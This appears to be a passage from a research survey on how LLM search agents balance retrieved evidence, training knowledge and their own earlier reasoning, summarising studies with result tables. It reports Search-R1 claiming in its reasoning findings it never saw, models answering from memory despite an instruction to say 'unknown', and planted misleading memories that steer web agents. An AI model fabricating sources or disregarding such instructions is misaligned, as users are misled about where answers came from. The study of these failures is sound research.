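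The table gives averages over the two sets of questions. The remaining runs ended without an answer.

| Model | Abstained with normal search | Abstained after refusal | Correct from memory after refusal | Wrong after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 45% | 47% |
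| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 33% | 40% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 94% |

The Qwen models nearly always accepted the refusal and said they did not know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost always answered anyway, using what they had learned in training, and Opus was right about as often as it was wrong. The scoring matched text, so it probably counted some correct answers as wrong.

Answering after the search tool reports that the index has no answer is different from overruling a retrieved fact, because that message doesn't contradict anything the model knows. The agents also had no instruction to answer only from search results. In a separate test, the researchers kept the normal search tool but told the agents to answer "unknown" if they lacked supporting evidence. Sonnet and Opus then abstained on 17% of the questions, so they mostly kept answering even when instructed not to.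 A user who reads such an answer after a long search could easily assume that the agent found it.

In 72% of its wrong runs after refusals, Search-R1, an older model trained for search, reported in its reasoning a finding that it had never seen. In one run it wrote "I found out that" after four refusals in a row. Its training rewarded only correct answers, never admissions of ignorance.

With the normal tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage. When the passages were still there, a warning that they were unreliable raised abstention by only about five points on average in the two models tested with it.

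### Obsolete statements

A retrieved fact arguably shouldn't always override an agent's own inference, since its source may be wrong or out of date. To avoid state drift, an agent has to follow the current statement over an outdated one.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this with invented updates. In one example, a statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The prompt told the models to use only the numbered statements and to treat higher numbers as newer, so the correct answer was Kyd. For each of 74 such questions, the researchers compared two sets of four statements. The first set contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. The second replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete one.

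Adding the obsolete statement lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, it gave the obsolete value.

Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and many of the other obsolete values also matched common knowledge. Poikarayil and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of an old statement from the effect of training. But training alone wasn't enough to produce the error. Both models had presumably learned about Beaumarchais in training, yet they still answered Kyd in the first condition. They switched to Beaumarchais only when a sentence in the context agreed with their training.

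The evidence-integration law may explain this. If two sentences support competing answers and have equal tilts, the tilts cancel and only the prior affects the answer. In the worked example, a model with a prior weight of 0.4 would then keep its guess about 77% of the time. Exact cancellation is a simplification, because Kawada and Kellis found that the later of two messages tended to count for more, and here the current statement came later. Even so, a modest prior could outweigh a correct fact when other text in the context supports the wrong answer, such as a guess the agent wrote down earlier.

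More retrieval can make the problem worse. When Poikarayil and colleagues let the search return 512 tokens of statements instead of 64, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the current statement was always present. The old statements were already there at 64 tokens, so the extra material must have made it harder for the model to choose between the old statements and the current one.

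Stronger models handle simple cases of this kind well. *When Context Changes* (2026) repeated an old value in the prompt, marked it as obsolete and asked for the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B gave the old value on 15% of prompts when the repetition was far from the question and on 37% when it was near. GPT-4o never gave it in 1,200 prompts.

*ViAdminShift* (2026) used real changes from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. When old and new passages of the same type appeared together, small models gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time. Adding each passage's date reduced that rate by at most four percentage points. Five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers 0% to 5% of the time. These models also differed from the small ones in size or maker, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result fits a pattern in which models choose correctly between documents more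 often when the correct one agrees with their training.

### Memories that agents follow too readily

Agents also retrieve advice from stored memories, and it may not suit the current task. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents short passages of plausible but wrong advice that named real buttons and links on the site. Five models followed the advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of tasks. The rate hardly depended on the model's ability, so the strongest models' success rates could fall the furthest. On tasks where the model followed the advice, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 49% to 24%. Gemma-4-E4B's fell only from 23% to 21%, a drop that could be due to chance.

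The researchers had chosen those tasks partly because memories affected the outcome, which may exaggerate the harm. They therefore built a second set of 231 tasks without using that criterion. Wrong advice lowered the success rates of four models by 10 to 26 percentage points. Good advice raised them by 25 to 31 points, so an agent that ignored its memories would also have done badly.

One group of these tasks especially resembles the failure in which an agent overrules an observation. The web page gave the agent an explicit correction, but its stored memory contained advice to ignore such corrections. Without the memory, the four models completed 4% to 25% of the tasks. With it, three completed none and the fourth completed about 2%. Chen and colleagues supplied the memories, so the study doesn't show how often agents write such advice for themselves.

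A memory can also be true but irrelevant to the task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories about a user's private habits and asked them to make a tool call for professional work. In one scenario, the agent has a memory that the user likes to skim novels quickly, and it has to merge a large product catalog. The memory may lead it to choose "quick" validation when the job needs a comprehensive check.

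Across eight models, such memories worsened 38% to 83% of the important settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce the largest effect, so these are worst-case rates and don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Some of the harm came from memory software, which often dropped the personal context of a preference and saved it as a general instruction. The saved memory then no longer showed that the preference concerned novels. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the rate of bad settings from 50% to 33%, still well above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every harmful memory from the benchmark, but in harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it kept only 61% of the relevant ones.

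### When overruling a source is justified

A model that always defers to its sources will repeat their errors, and one that never does gains nothing from searching. Kawada and Kellis derive the reliability a source needs before consulting it improves a model's accuracy:

minimum reliability = (G − W) / (C − W)

G is the model's accuracy without the source. C is its accuracy when the source proposes a correct answer, and W is its accuracy when the source proposes a wrong one. The formula assumes that C is higher than W and that the source's actual reliability doesn't affect how the model treats it.

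Suppose a model answers 70% of a certain kind of question correctly by itself, 95% with a correct suggestion and 20% with a wrong one. The source has to be right at least 67% of the time to be worth consulting. If the model knows little about the subject and the figures are instead 10%, 90% and 5%, the source only has to be right 6% of the time. A rule based only on the source will therefore go wrong on some questions, because the same source can help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones.

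In the arithmetic tests, wrong suggestions close to the right value raised models' accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they could almost never solve, but lowered it from 76% to 22% on problems they usually solved. A model that can't judge its own competence is still better off deferring to a fairly good source by default. When a source was right 80% of the time, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with the best policy, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

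A model could use its confidence to estimate its competence. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability of a model's answer without a document to the probability of its answer with one, and choosing the answer whose probability ranked higher among answers of its type. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. The rate at which it wrongly followed a document fell from 30% to 11%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2% to 9%. Wrongly keeping its own answer would matter more in ordinary research, where most retrieved pages are probably correct, than in a benchmark full of altered documents.

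An agent's confidence in its guess is already part of its prior, so counting it again as evidence would be a mistake under Bayes' rule. An agent should overrule a specific source only for a reason that doesn't depend on its earlier guess. It might redo a calculation, find a more recent document, notice that the page describes someone else, or confirm the point in a second source that didn't copy the first.

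The check also has to affect the answer. Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles show that a model can reject a claim and then use it anyway, so a harness can't rely on a critical remark in the reasoning to keep the claim out of the answer. Making the model more suspicious in general is a poor substitute for an effective check. When Chen and colleagues added a warning to verify memories before acting, Qwen3.5-27B lost 17 fewer points to bad advice but also gained 11 fewer points from good advice.

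Finally, the agent should tell the user when it has overruled a source, and why. Users can't judge the decision if they see only the final answer, and most of the responses that Luo and colleagues studied didn't mention the conflict. By these standards, an agent may reject the calculator's answer of 137, because it can redo the sum and show the result. But an agent that has described Eleanor de Bohun as Humphrey's aunt has no comparable grounds for rejecting the paragraph that identifies her as his mother.

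## What the model attends to in a long context

By the time an agent answers, the paragraph it needs may be tens of thousands of tokens back. A language model draws on earlier text through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. In search agents running on Qwen models, more than half of the attention went to the agents' own earlier reasoning, and only about a quarter went to the pages they had retrieved.

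### How attention works

Language models process text in layers, and most layers contain several attention heads. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the current token is looking for, the key is what other tokens' queries are compared with, and the value is the information the token passes on. The head compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token so far and turns the results into weights:

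aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here aⱼ is the weight on token j, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. The weights add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

This simplified example treats three passages from the Humphrey question as single tokens: the paragraph that identifies Mary as Eleanor's sister, the model's own note that Eleanor seems to be the aunt, and an unrelated passage. With d = 256, the head divides each raw comparison by 16, so values of 32, 48 and 0 give scores of 2, 3 and 0. The last column adds 50 more unrelated passages.

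| Text | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight with 50 more unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved paragraph | 2 | 7.4 | 26% | 9% |
| Model's own note | 3 | 20.1 | 71% | 26% |
| Unrelated text | 0 | 1 each | 4% | 65% in total |

If the note scores one point higher than the paragraph, it gets 2.7 times the weight. Adding unrelated text takes weight away from both but doesn't change that ratio. A real model repeats this calculation in many attention heads, and some may give more weight to the paragraph and others to the note.

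### Why position matters

A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore use text at the start of the context, and that text's information can reach the answer by many routes. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a disadvantage for the middle of the context from the architecture alone, before any training. In its analysis, the start has a lasting advantage, and the end benefits from the connections that carry each token's own information directly from layer to layer. The middle's disadvantage became relatively larger over the first 100 training steps, but those steps are too small a part of training to show how large it is in a finished model.

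*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made the effect of position widely known. They gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and changed where that document appeared. Models did best when that document came near the beginning or the end. With GPT-3.5, putting it in the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

The effect is much smaller in current models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, with 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, but 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Gaps of two or three points on 500 questions could be due to chance. Some models had larger gaps in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

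Letting DeepSeek's models reason before answering reduced the differences further. The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. The most common error that reasoning avoided, at 38%, was failing to reconcile conflicting documents. But the other 19 documents in each test were irrelevant, which makes the task easier than research, where many retrieved pages are nearly on topic.

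Some models still show large effects on harder tests. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a math problem either at the end of a long context or in the middle, surrounded by other math problems with worked solutions. The accuracy of MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, was 12 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end when the context had 8,000 tokens, and 88 points lower at 64,000. For three of four newer models, the gap was no more than 6 points at every length. But when the surrounding problems came without worked solutions, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points.

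Repeating the problem at the end of an 8,000-token context restored accuracy to within 4 points of the normal level in all nine models. This suggests the models could solve the problem but had trouble with its position. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the context matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. The models may therefore have answered the wrong question rather than overlooked a fact. An agent's harness normally puts the user's question at the start of the context.

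### Why length matters

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested position and length together by inserting invented facts into novels by Balzac. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found nearly all of the facts at every position, in contexts of up to a million tokens for Gemini and 128,000 for DeepSeek. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 79% overall and 68% at its maximum of about 175,000 tokens. It did worse when it had to draw a conclusion from the facts, and its accuracy fell to nearly 50% when they were in the middle of the context.

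GPT-5 mini found 89% of the facts at its maximum context length, but only 72% when the prompt told it to report if the answer wasn't in the text. With that instruction, it began reporting that information was missing when the text contained it. A harness that uses such an instruction to prevent guessing may therefore also lose some correct answers.

An agent's context differs from a novel because it also contains the results of the agent's own decisions. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made agents keep working until their contexts reached a set length, restarting from the question for each length. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on search tasks rose from 5% to 18%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 21% to 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 49% to 30% on tasks that required many different tools.

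Agents solved some tasks with a shorter context but failed them with a longer one. The researchers suggest that the accumulated history interfered with correct reasoning, but they note that an agent may take a different path each time it runs. The harness also told agents to continue when they tried to stop, which gave them more opportunities to abandon a correct answer. Scores on ordinary long-context tests correlated only weakly with the agents' results, so a model that finds every fact in a novel may still use its own search results poorly.

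### Training knowledge in longer contexts

A longer context can also make a model rely more on what it learned in training. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested this in *Harnessing the Unseen* (2026) with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they chose 300 examples about people and things for which it consistently gave the same answer without any documents. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with or contradicted that answer, and added increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

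Both models did better when the passage agreed with their training. With Llama, the gap grew to as much as 10 points in longer contexts. When the passage contradicted their training, the models became more likely to give their original answer as the context grew, although they still usually followed the passage. Diluted attention may explain this, since irrelevant text takes attention away from the passage but doesn't change what the model learned in training. The study didn't test that explanation, and both models are small and old, and answered without reasoning.

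An agent's guess based on training may become harder to correct late in a long search, even if the page with the right answer is still in the context. The effect could be smaller in current large models.

STRING makes distant text easier for a model to use by changing how the model represents distances between tokens. Fu and colleagues found that it improved answers when the context contained the right information. But when the context was irrelevant or misleading and the model already knew the answer, STRING made the model more likely to copy something wrong from the text.

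### What search agents attend to

Zhang and colleagues, who studied masking old observations, also measured attention in agents on BrowseComp-Plus. They sampled 150 runs for each of three combinations: Qwen3.5-4B with a keyword search engine, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B with AgentIR, a search engine trained for agents. They recorded the attention weights at the first token of each new piece of reasoning, averaged them over heads and layers, and added them up for each kind of text.

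Reasoning from past turns received 53.7% of the attention, and observations received 25.6%. The rest went to other text, such as the instructions, the user's question and the current step.

Attention to observations fell quickly with age. The most recent observation received about 10% of all attention, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. Observations from the most recent tenth of past turns received 65% of all attention to observations. Attention to reasoning was spread more evenly. It also peaked at the most recent turn, but rose again to about 4% for the oldest turns, where agents typically break down the question and make a plan.

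The difference is larger per token, because observations made up more than 85% of the content in these agents' contexts. That leaves less than 15% for reasoning and everything else. If reasoning accounted for all of that 15%, the attention per percentage point of text would be:

- reasoning: 53.7 / 15 ≈ 3.6
- observations: 25.6 / 85 ≈ 0.3

A token of reasoning would then receive about 12 times as much attention as a token of retrieved text. If reasoning made up only 10% of the text, the ratio would be about 18.

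This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples. The 85% is an average over more combinations of models and search engines, measured at the end of each run. The attention figures come from reasoning steps throughout the runs, when the agents had retrieved less text, so the true ratio could be lower. The average also doesn't distinguish between a page the agent has just opened and one from 20 turns ago.

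The measurements also cover only a quarter of each model's layers. The other layers use linear attention, which condenses earlier text and doesn't produce the same kind of weights. Li, Ming and colleagues compared the two types in Qwen3-Next, another model that mixes them, and found that the standard layers drew on text from further back. So the figures for the search agents probably describe the layers that use distant text most.

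The researchers measured attention when the agent was starting to reason, not when it was answering. Earlier reasoning is a natural example to follow when starting to reason again, whatever facts it contains. The balance of attention could be different when the agent writes a name or a number in its answer.

### How an answer reads the reasoning before it

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, measured attention while models were writing their answers. They used three small reasoning models on school math problems. For each token of the answer, they calculated the average position of its attention within the reasoning trace:

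yᵢ = Σⱼ tⱼ Pᵢⱼ

Here tⱼ is the position of reasoning token j, from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of answer token i's attention that token j receives. The shares count only attention to the trace, so they don't show how much the answer drew on the original question. An average can also mislead, because an answer token that divides its attention equally between positions 0.2 and 0.8 has an average of 0.5 but gives none to the middle.

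In correct solutions, this average usually moved forward through the trace as the model wrote its answer. The model also returned repeatedly to a few important places, such as the conditions of the problem, the plan and the conclusions. Three people looked for this pattern in 200 solutions from one model and agreed on 197.

| | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 159 | 12 |
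| Wrong answer | 3 | 23 |

When the model read its reasoning in an orderly way, 98% of its answers were correct, compared with 34% when it didn't. It read this way and copied a mistake only three times, as a model that trusts a wrong conclusion might. Most wrong answers came with scattered attention. These math problems had no retrieved pages that could contradict the reasoning, so an agent might behave differently.

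The pattern may also be a result of good reasoning rather than a cause of correct answers, because a clear trace is easier to follow. The researchers tried to test for a causal effect by shifting the model's activations toward those seen in correct solutions with orderly reading. Accuracy rose by up to 2.6%. However, they calculated the shift by comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones, so it could have improved something other than how the model read its trace.

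### Why attention does not prove what caused an answer

A token's effect depends on its value as well as its weight. In the example with three passages, the note received 71% of the attention and the paragraph 26%. If each value is a single number, 0.1 for the note and 1 for the paragraph, the note contributes 0.07 to the output and the paragraph 0.26, so the paragraph has more influence despite receiving less attention.

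*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes earlier research on "attention sinks", tokens at the start of a context that attract a lot of weight even when their meaning is unimportant. A sink could explain the attention to the oldest reasoning. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because they added up the weights over whole passages, but a single token with a very high weight would also raise the total for its passage.

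Averaging across heads can hide the attention that matters most. The figures for the two smaller search models are averages over 128 heads. If one head put all of its weight on the decisive sentence and the others put none there, the average would be less than 1%, but that head might still determine the answer.

Most importantly for agents, reasoning often restates evidence. Once an agent has read that Mary is Eleanor's sister and written this down, it can use the fact by attending to its own sentence. An agent can therefore attend heavily to its reasoning and still base its answer on retrieved evidence. This is a problem only if the sentence is wrong or leaves out something the agent needs, and attention weights don't show whether either is true.

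To find out what an answer depends on, researchers have to change or remove text and see whether the answer changes. Some experiments change the order of the evidence and a written conclusion. Zhang and colleagues removed old observations.

### What happens when old observations disappear

The retention window, K, is the number of recent turns whose observations stay visible. It was 5 in these experiments, so at turn 12, for example, the agent sees the observations from turns 7 to 11. The harness replaces each older observation with a placeholder that records which tool the agent called and what it asked for. It never masks error messages, so that the agent can avoid repeating a faulty tool call.

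The full pages remain in the page pool, where the harness adds new pages but never changes or deletes old ones. Each page has a permanent number, and the agent can reopen it or search it for an exact phrase.

The table gives a selection of the results. For GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, the agents searched the live web.

| Model | Benchmark and search engine | Accuracy without masking | Accuracy with masking | Change in points |
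|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp-Plus, keyword search | 23.6% | 29.9% | +6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | BrowseComp-Plus, AgentIR | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | BrowseComp-Plus, AgentIR | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | BrowseComp-Plus, AgentIR | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | BrowseComp-Plus, AgentIR | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus, AgentIR | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 |
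| GPT-OSS-120B | GAIA, live web | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | xBench-DeepSearch, live web | 70.0% | 78.0% | +8.0 |

Masking helped most when a good search engine had found the evidence but the model was only moderately good at using it. With keyword search, agents found only about half of the relevant documents, which limited how much removing irrelevant text could help. The strongest models gained little or lost accuracy, presumably because they could already ignore most irrelevant text. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B are the same size but differ in their training, so size doesn't explain the difference.

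These results fit the attention measurements. Agents had mostly stopped attending to old observations and could usually do without them. Masking also made the agents' own writing a larger share of the context, and accuracy still rose in most settings. The agents had probably written down much of what they needed from the pages.

But masking also left room for more turns, and on BrowseComp-Plus the agents made between 20 and 92 additional tool calls per question. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra searching. Limiting both groups to the same number of calls would help separate the effect of extra searching from the effect of changing what the agents could see.

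The losses suggest that some models were still using observations more than five turns old, since removing unused text should have done no harm. Each of those observations typically received less than 1% of the attention in the three combinations that the researchers measured, so a page that receives very little attention might still supply a decisive fact.

The losses are small, however, and either could be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B's loss on GAIA is five questions out of 103, and Tongyi-DeepResearch's is about nine out of 830.

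Results on individual questions give somewhat better evidence. With masking, Qwen3.5-35B corrected about three wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. GPT-OSS-120B corrected about as many answers as it lost on BrowseComp-Plus, so its overall change of 0.1 points hides both benefits and harm. On questions that went from right to wrong, agents used more turns and more text as they searched again and reopened pages, which suggests they were missing something they had seen before. But the models chose their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed in both directions without masking.

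The page pool only partly protects against this loss. With or without masking, agents mostly reopened the page they had just found or the first one, and rarely those in between. If a page from the middle of a search contradicts something the agent wrote later, the agent could reopen the page, but it probably won't unless prompted.

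## What happens when a written conclusion and the evidence disagree

Small open-weight models that answer straight after their own reasoning usually repeat their written conclusion, even when the passage they were given contradicts it. When they receive the same reasoning and passage in a new request, they follow the passage much more often. Li and colleagues found this by deliberately making reasoning traces and evidence disagree. Unlike measurements of attention, their experiment shows which source an answer follows.

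### How the experiment creates a conflict

The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of test questions that need facts from more than one paragraph. The answer to one HotpotQA question is Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. The researchers created a conflict in three steps:

1. They kept the original paragraphs and made a second version in which a false birthplace replaced the real one throughout.
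2. A model reasoned once from the original paragraphs and once from the edited ones. Each trace stated the birthplace given in its own version.
3. The researchers paired each trace with each version of the paragraphs, and the model gave a short answer for each pair.

| | Trace from original paragraphs | Trace from edited paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| **Original paragraphs** | Agree | Conflict |
| **Edited paragraphs** | Conflict | Agree |

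In the two pairs where the evidence and the trace conflict, the answer shows which one the model followed. The other two pairs show how accurate the model is when there is no conflict.

An older Google model, Gemma 3 27B, proposed the false answers. It then answered from each version separately, and the researchers kept only cases where it gave the intended answer both times. This left 683 pairs of versions from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. For each model they tested, they also dropped cases where a trace didn't state its own version's answer or mentioned the other version's answer. The models therefore answered partly different sets of questions.

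The researchers compared two ways of producing the answer. The first, continuation, uses a prompt containing the question and the evidence, followed by the stored trace in the part of the text reserved for the model's reasoning. The software then closes that part and the model answers. The second, a separate answer call, is a new request with reasoning turned off that lists the question, the trace and then the evidence. Both methods use the same traces and evidence, and the model does no new reasoning in either.

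In the Fallon example, Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, reasoned from the edited paragraphs and then had to answer from the original ones. It gave the false birthplace in continuation and the real one in a separate call.

Something like continuation may have happened in the Humphrey runs, because the page comes first and the model's own conclusion comes right before its answer.

### How often the models followed the evidence

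The table shows results for the three models that answered both ways, with only the necessary paragraphs as evidence. The last two columns show how many percentage points the trace added to accuracy when it agreed with the evidence.

| Model and test set | Followed evidence, continuation | Followed evidence, separate call | Gain from trace, continuation | Gain from trace, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
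| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

Models followed the evidence 29.9 to 60.6 points more often when they answered in a separate call than when they continued from the trace. In continuation, most answers that didn't follow the evidence repeated the trace's conclusion. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, 69.4% did so, compared with 15.9% in a separate call.

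This improvement came with little loss of accuracy when the trace and the evidence agreed. The separate call was at most 1.9 points less accurate than continuation for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B, and it was more accurate for Qwen3-14B.

Models followed the trace more often when it stated the original answer and the evidence contained the false one. They may have known the original answer from training, although some edited passages may still have hinted at it. The separate call helped whether the trace stated the original answer or the false one. An agent's guess often comes from training too, so it may be harder to correct than a mistake the agent made while reading.

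DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the study, showed this difference most clearly. The researchers tested it only with a separate call, on 149 HotpotQA pairs. It followed the trace in 16.1% of cases when the trace stated the false answer and in 54.4% when the trace stated the original answer. Overall, it followed the evidence 58.4% of the time, less often than the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, though the two models were tested on different sets of questions.

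Size made a modest difference among the Qwen3 models. On the HotpotQA pairs that all four models could use, evidence-following in continuation rose from 8.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 21.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one. On MuSiQue it rose from 4.3% to 18.6%. Changing how Qwen3-14B answered had a much larger effect than this eightfold increase in size.

Irrelevant paragraphs made the separate call less effective. When the researchers put back the distracting paragraphs that normally accompany each question, evidence-following in a separate call changed as follows:

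| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.0% → 71.0% | 62.1% → 41.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 74.2% → 73.9% | 59.5% → 52.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.1% → 45.5% | 40.7% → 25.3% |

When the distracting paragraphs were included, Qwen3-14B followed the trace more often than the evidence on both test sets, and gpt-oss-20b did so on MuSiQue. An agent that sends everything it has read to a separate call may therefore benefit much less than one that selects the relevant passages first.

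### Relying on a trace and deferring to it

Researchers often test whether a model uses its reasoning by deleting the reasoning and measuring how much accuracy falls. This test shows little difference between continuation and a separate call. Deleting the reasoning lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on HotpotQA from 96.7% to 92.0% in continuation and from 96.2% to 91.6% in a separate call. Across all three models and both test sets, the two losses never differed by more than 4.7 points, and neither method consistently lost more accuracy.

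The deletion test measures how much the model needs the trace. With the right paragraphs in view, gpt-oss-20b could answer most HotpotQA questions without a trace, so deleting it affected only the few questions that the model couldn't answer otherwise. The test doesn't show what the model would do if the trace were wrong, because a model that rarely needs the trace may still copy it whenever it is present.

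Conversely, a model can benefit from its earlier reasoning and still abandon it when the evidence disagrees. In a separate call, Gemma4-E4B gained 19 points on MuSiQue from its traces but followed the evidence in most conflicts. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will correct itself therefore has to test it with conflicting evidence.

### Whether the most recent text wins

Continuation and the separate call differ in several ways. In continuation, the trace comes last, as part of the model's own reasoning, and the original instruction to reason stays in place. In the separate call, the evidence comes last, the trace is part of the user's message, and the instruction asks for a short answer. To find out how much the order mattered, Li and colleagues used the separate call and changed only the order of the trace and the evidence.

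| Model and test set | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 28.8% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 41.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 22.9% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 13.5% | 40.7% |

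Putting the trace last closed 60% to 91% of the gap between the separate call and continuation for Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B. For gpt-oss-20b, it closed 13% on HotpotQA and 40% on MuSiQue. Most of that model's gap came from placing the trace in its reasoning, from the different instruction, or from both. The researchers changed those two together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

When the researchers also labeled the trace in the separate call as the model's own earlier reasoning, models followed the evidence 3.2 to 7.7 points more often. If models trusted their own work more, the label should have made them follow the trace more often.

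The order matters for agents because a new page enters the context after the agent's earlier reasoning, so at first the page is the most recent text. The agent usually writes more reasoning before it answers, and if it repeats its old conclusion there, that conclusion becomes the most recent text again.

### The last line of the trace

Most of a trace's value is in its last line, where the conclusion usually is. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B the full set of paragraphs with different parts of their traces. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the full-trace result when the models got only the last line, but fell by 2.9 to 8.5 points when they got everything except the last line.

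This makes a wrong conclusion especially harmful. In another test, the researchers took traces that had led to correct answers and replaced the answer in them with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Between 40% and 64% of the answers became wrong, depending on the Qwen3 model and test set, although the traces still contained all the evidence. In 28% to 42% of cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting the reasoning step closest to the key evidence made only 5% to 16% of the answers wrong.

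A list of the necessary sentences from the sources, cut to the same length as the reasoning trace, helped the model about as much as the trace did on HotpotQA and scored 2.2 to 2.7 points higher on MuSiQue. However, the researchers used the tests' annotations to choose those sentences, and an agent would have to find them itself.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Good evidence helps more if the model sees it before it writes a conclusion. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of MuSiQue questions correctly when the distracting paragraphs were present throughout, 39.5% when they were removed only for the answering step, and 47.0% when they were removed before it reasoned.

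The researchers then had models reason from the distracting paragraphs alone, which normally led to a wrong answer, and supplied the right paragraphs afterward. They compared the two ways of answering on 1,578 HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b had failed both ways:

- When the old trace stayed in place, the right paragraphs corrected 4.1% of the failures in continuation and 32.4% in a separate call.
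- When the model wrote a new trace from the right paragraphs, it corrected 49.8% in continuation and 49.7% in a separate call.

Continuation and a separate call worked equally well with a new trace, so the choice between them mattered only when the old trace was present.

When the trace is right and the current evidence is poor, a separate call can lower accuracy slightly more than continuation does. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b a trace written from the right paragraphs, but the evidence it received contained only distracting paragraphs. On HotpotQA, its accuracy fell by 7.4 points in a separate call and 5.1 in continuation. On MuSiQue, the losses were almost equal.

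### Asking a model to check its reasoning

As a possible remedy, Li and colleagues warned Qwen3-14B in its prompt that the reasoning might be outdated, and told it to check each step and follow the evidence if the two disagreed. In another condition, the model reasoned again from the current evidence, with the old trace included as notes that might be outdated or wrong. The table gives the results on HotpotQA.

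| Method | Followed the trace | Followed the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Continuation with the instruction to check | 73.6% | 12.9% |
| Separate answer call | 34.0% | 60.1% |
| New reasoning | 4.4% | 86.6% |

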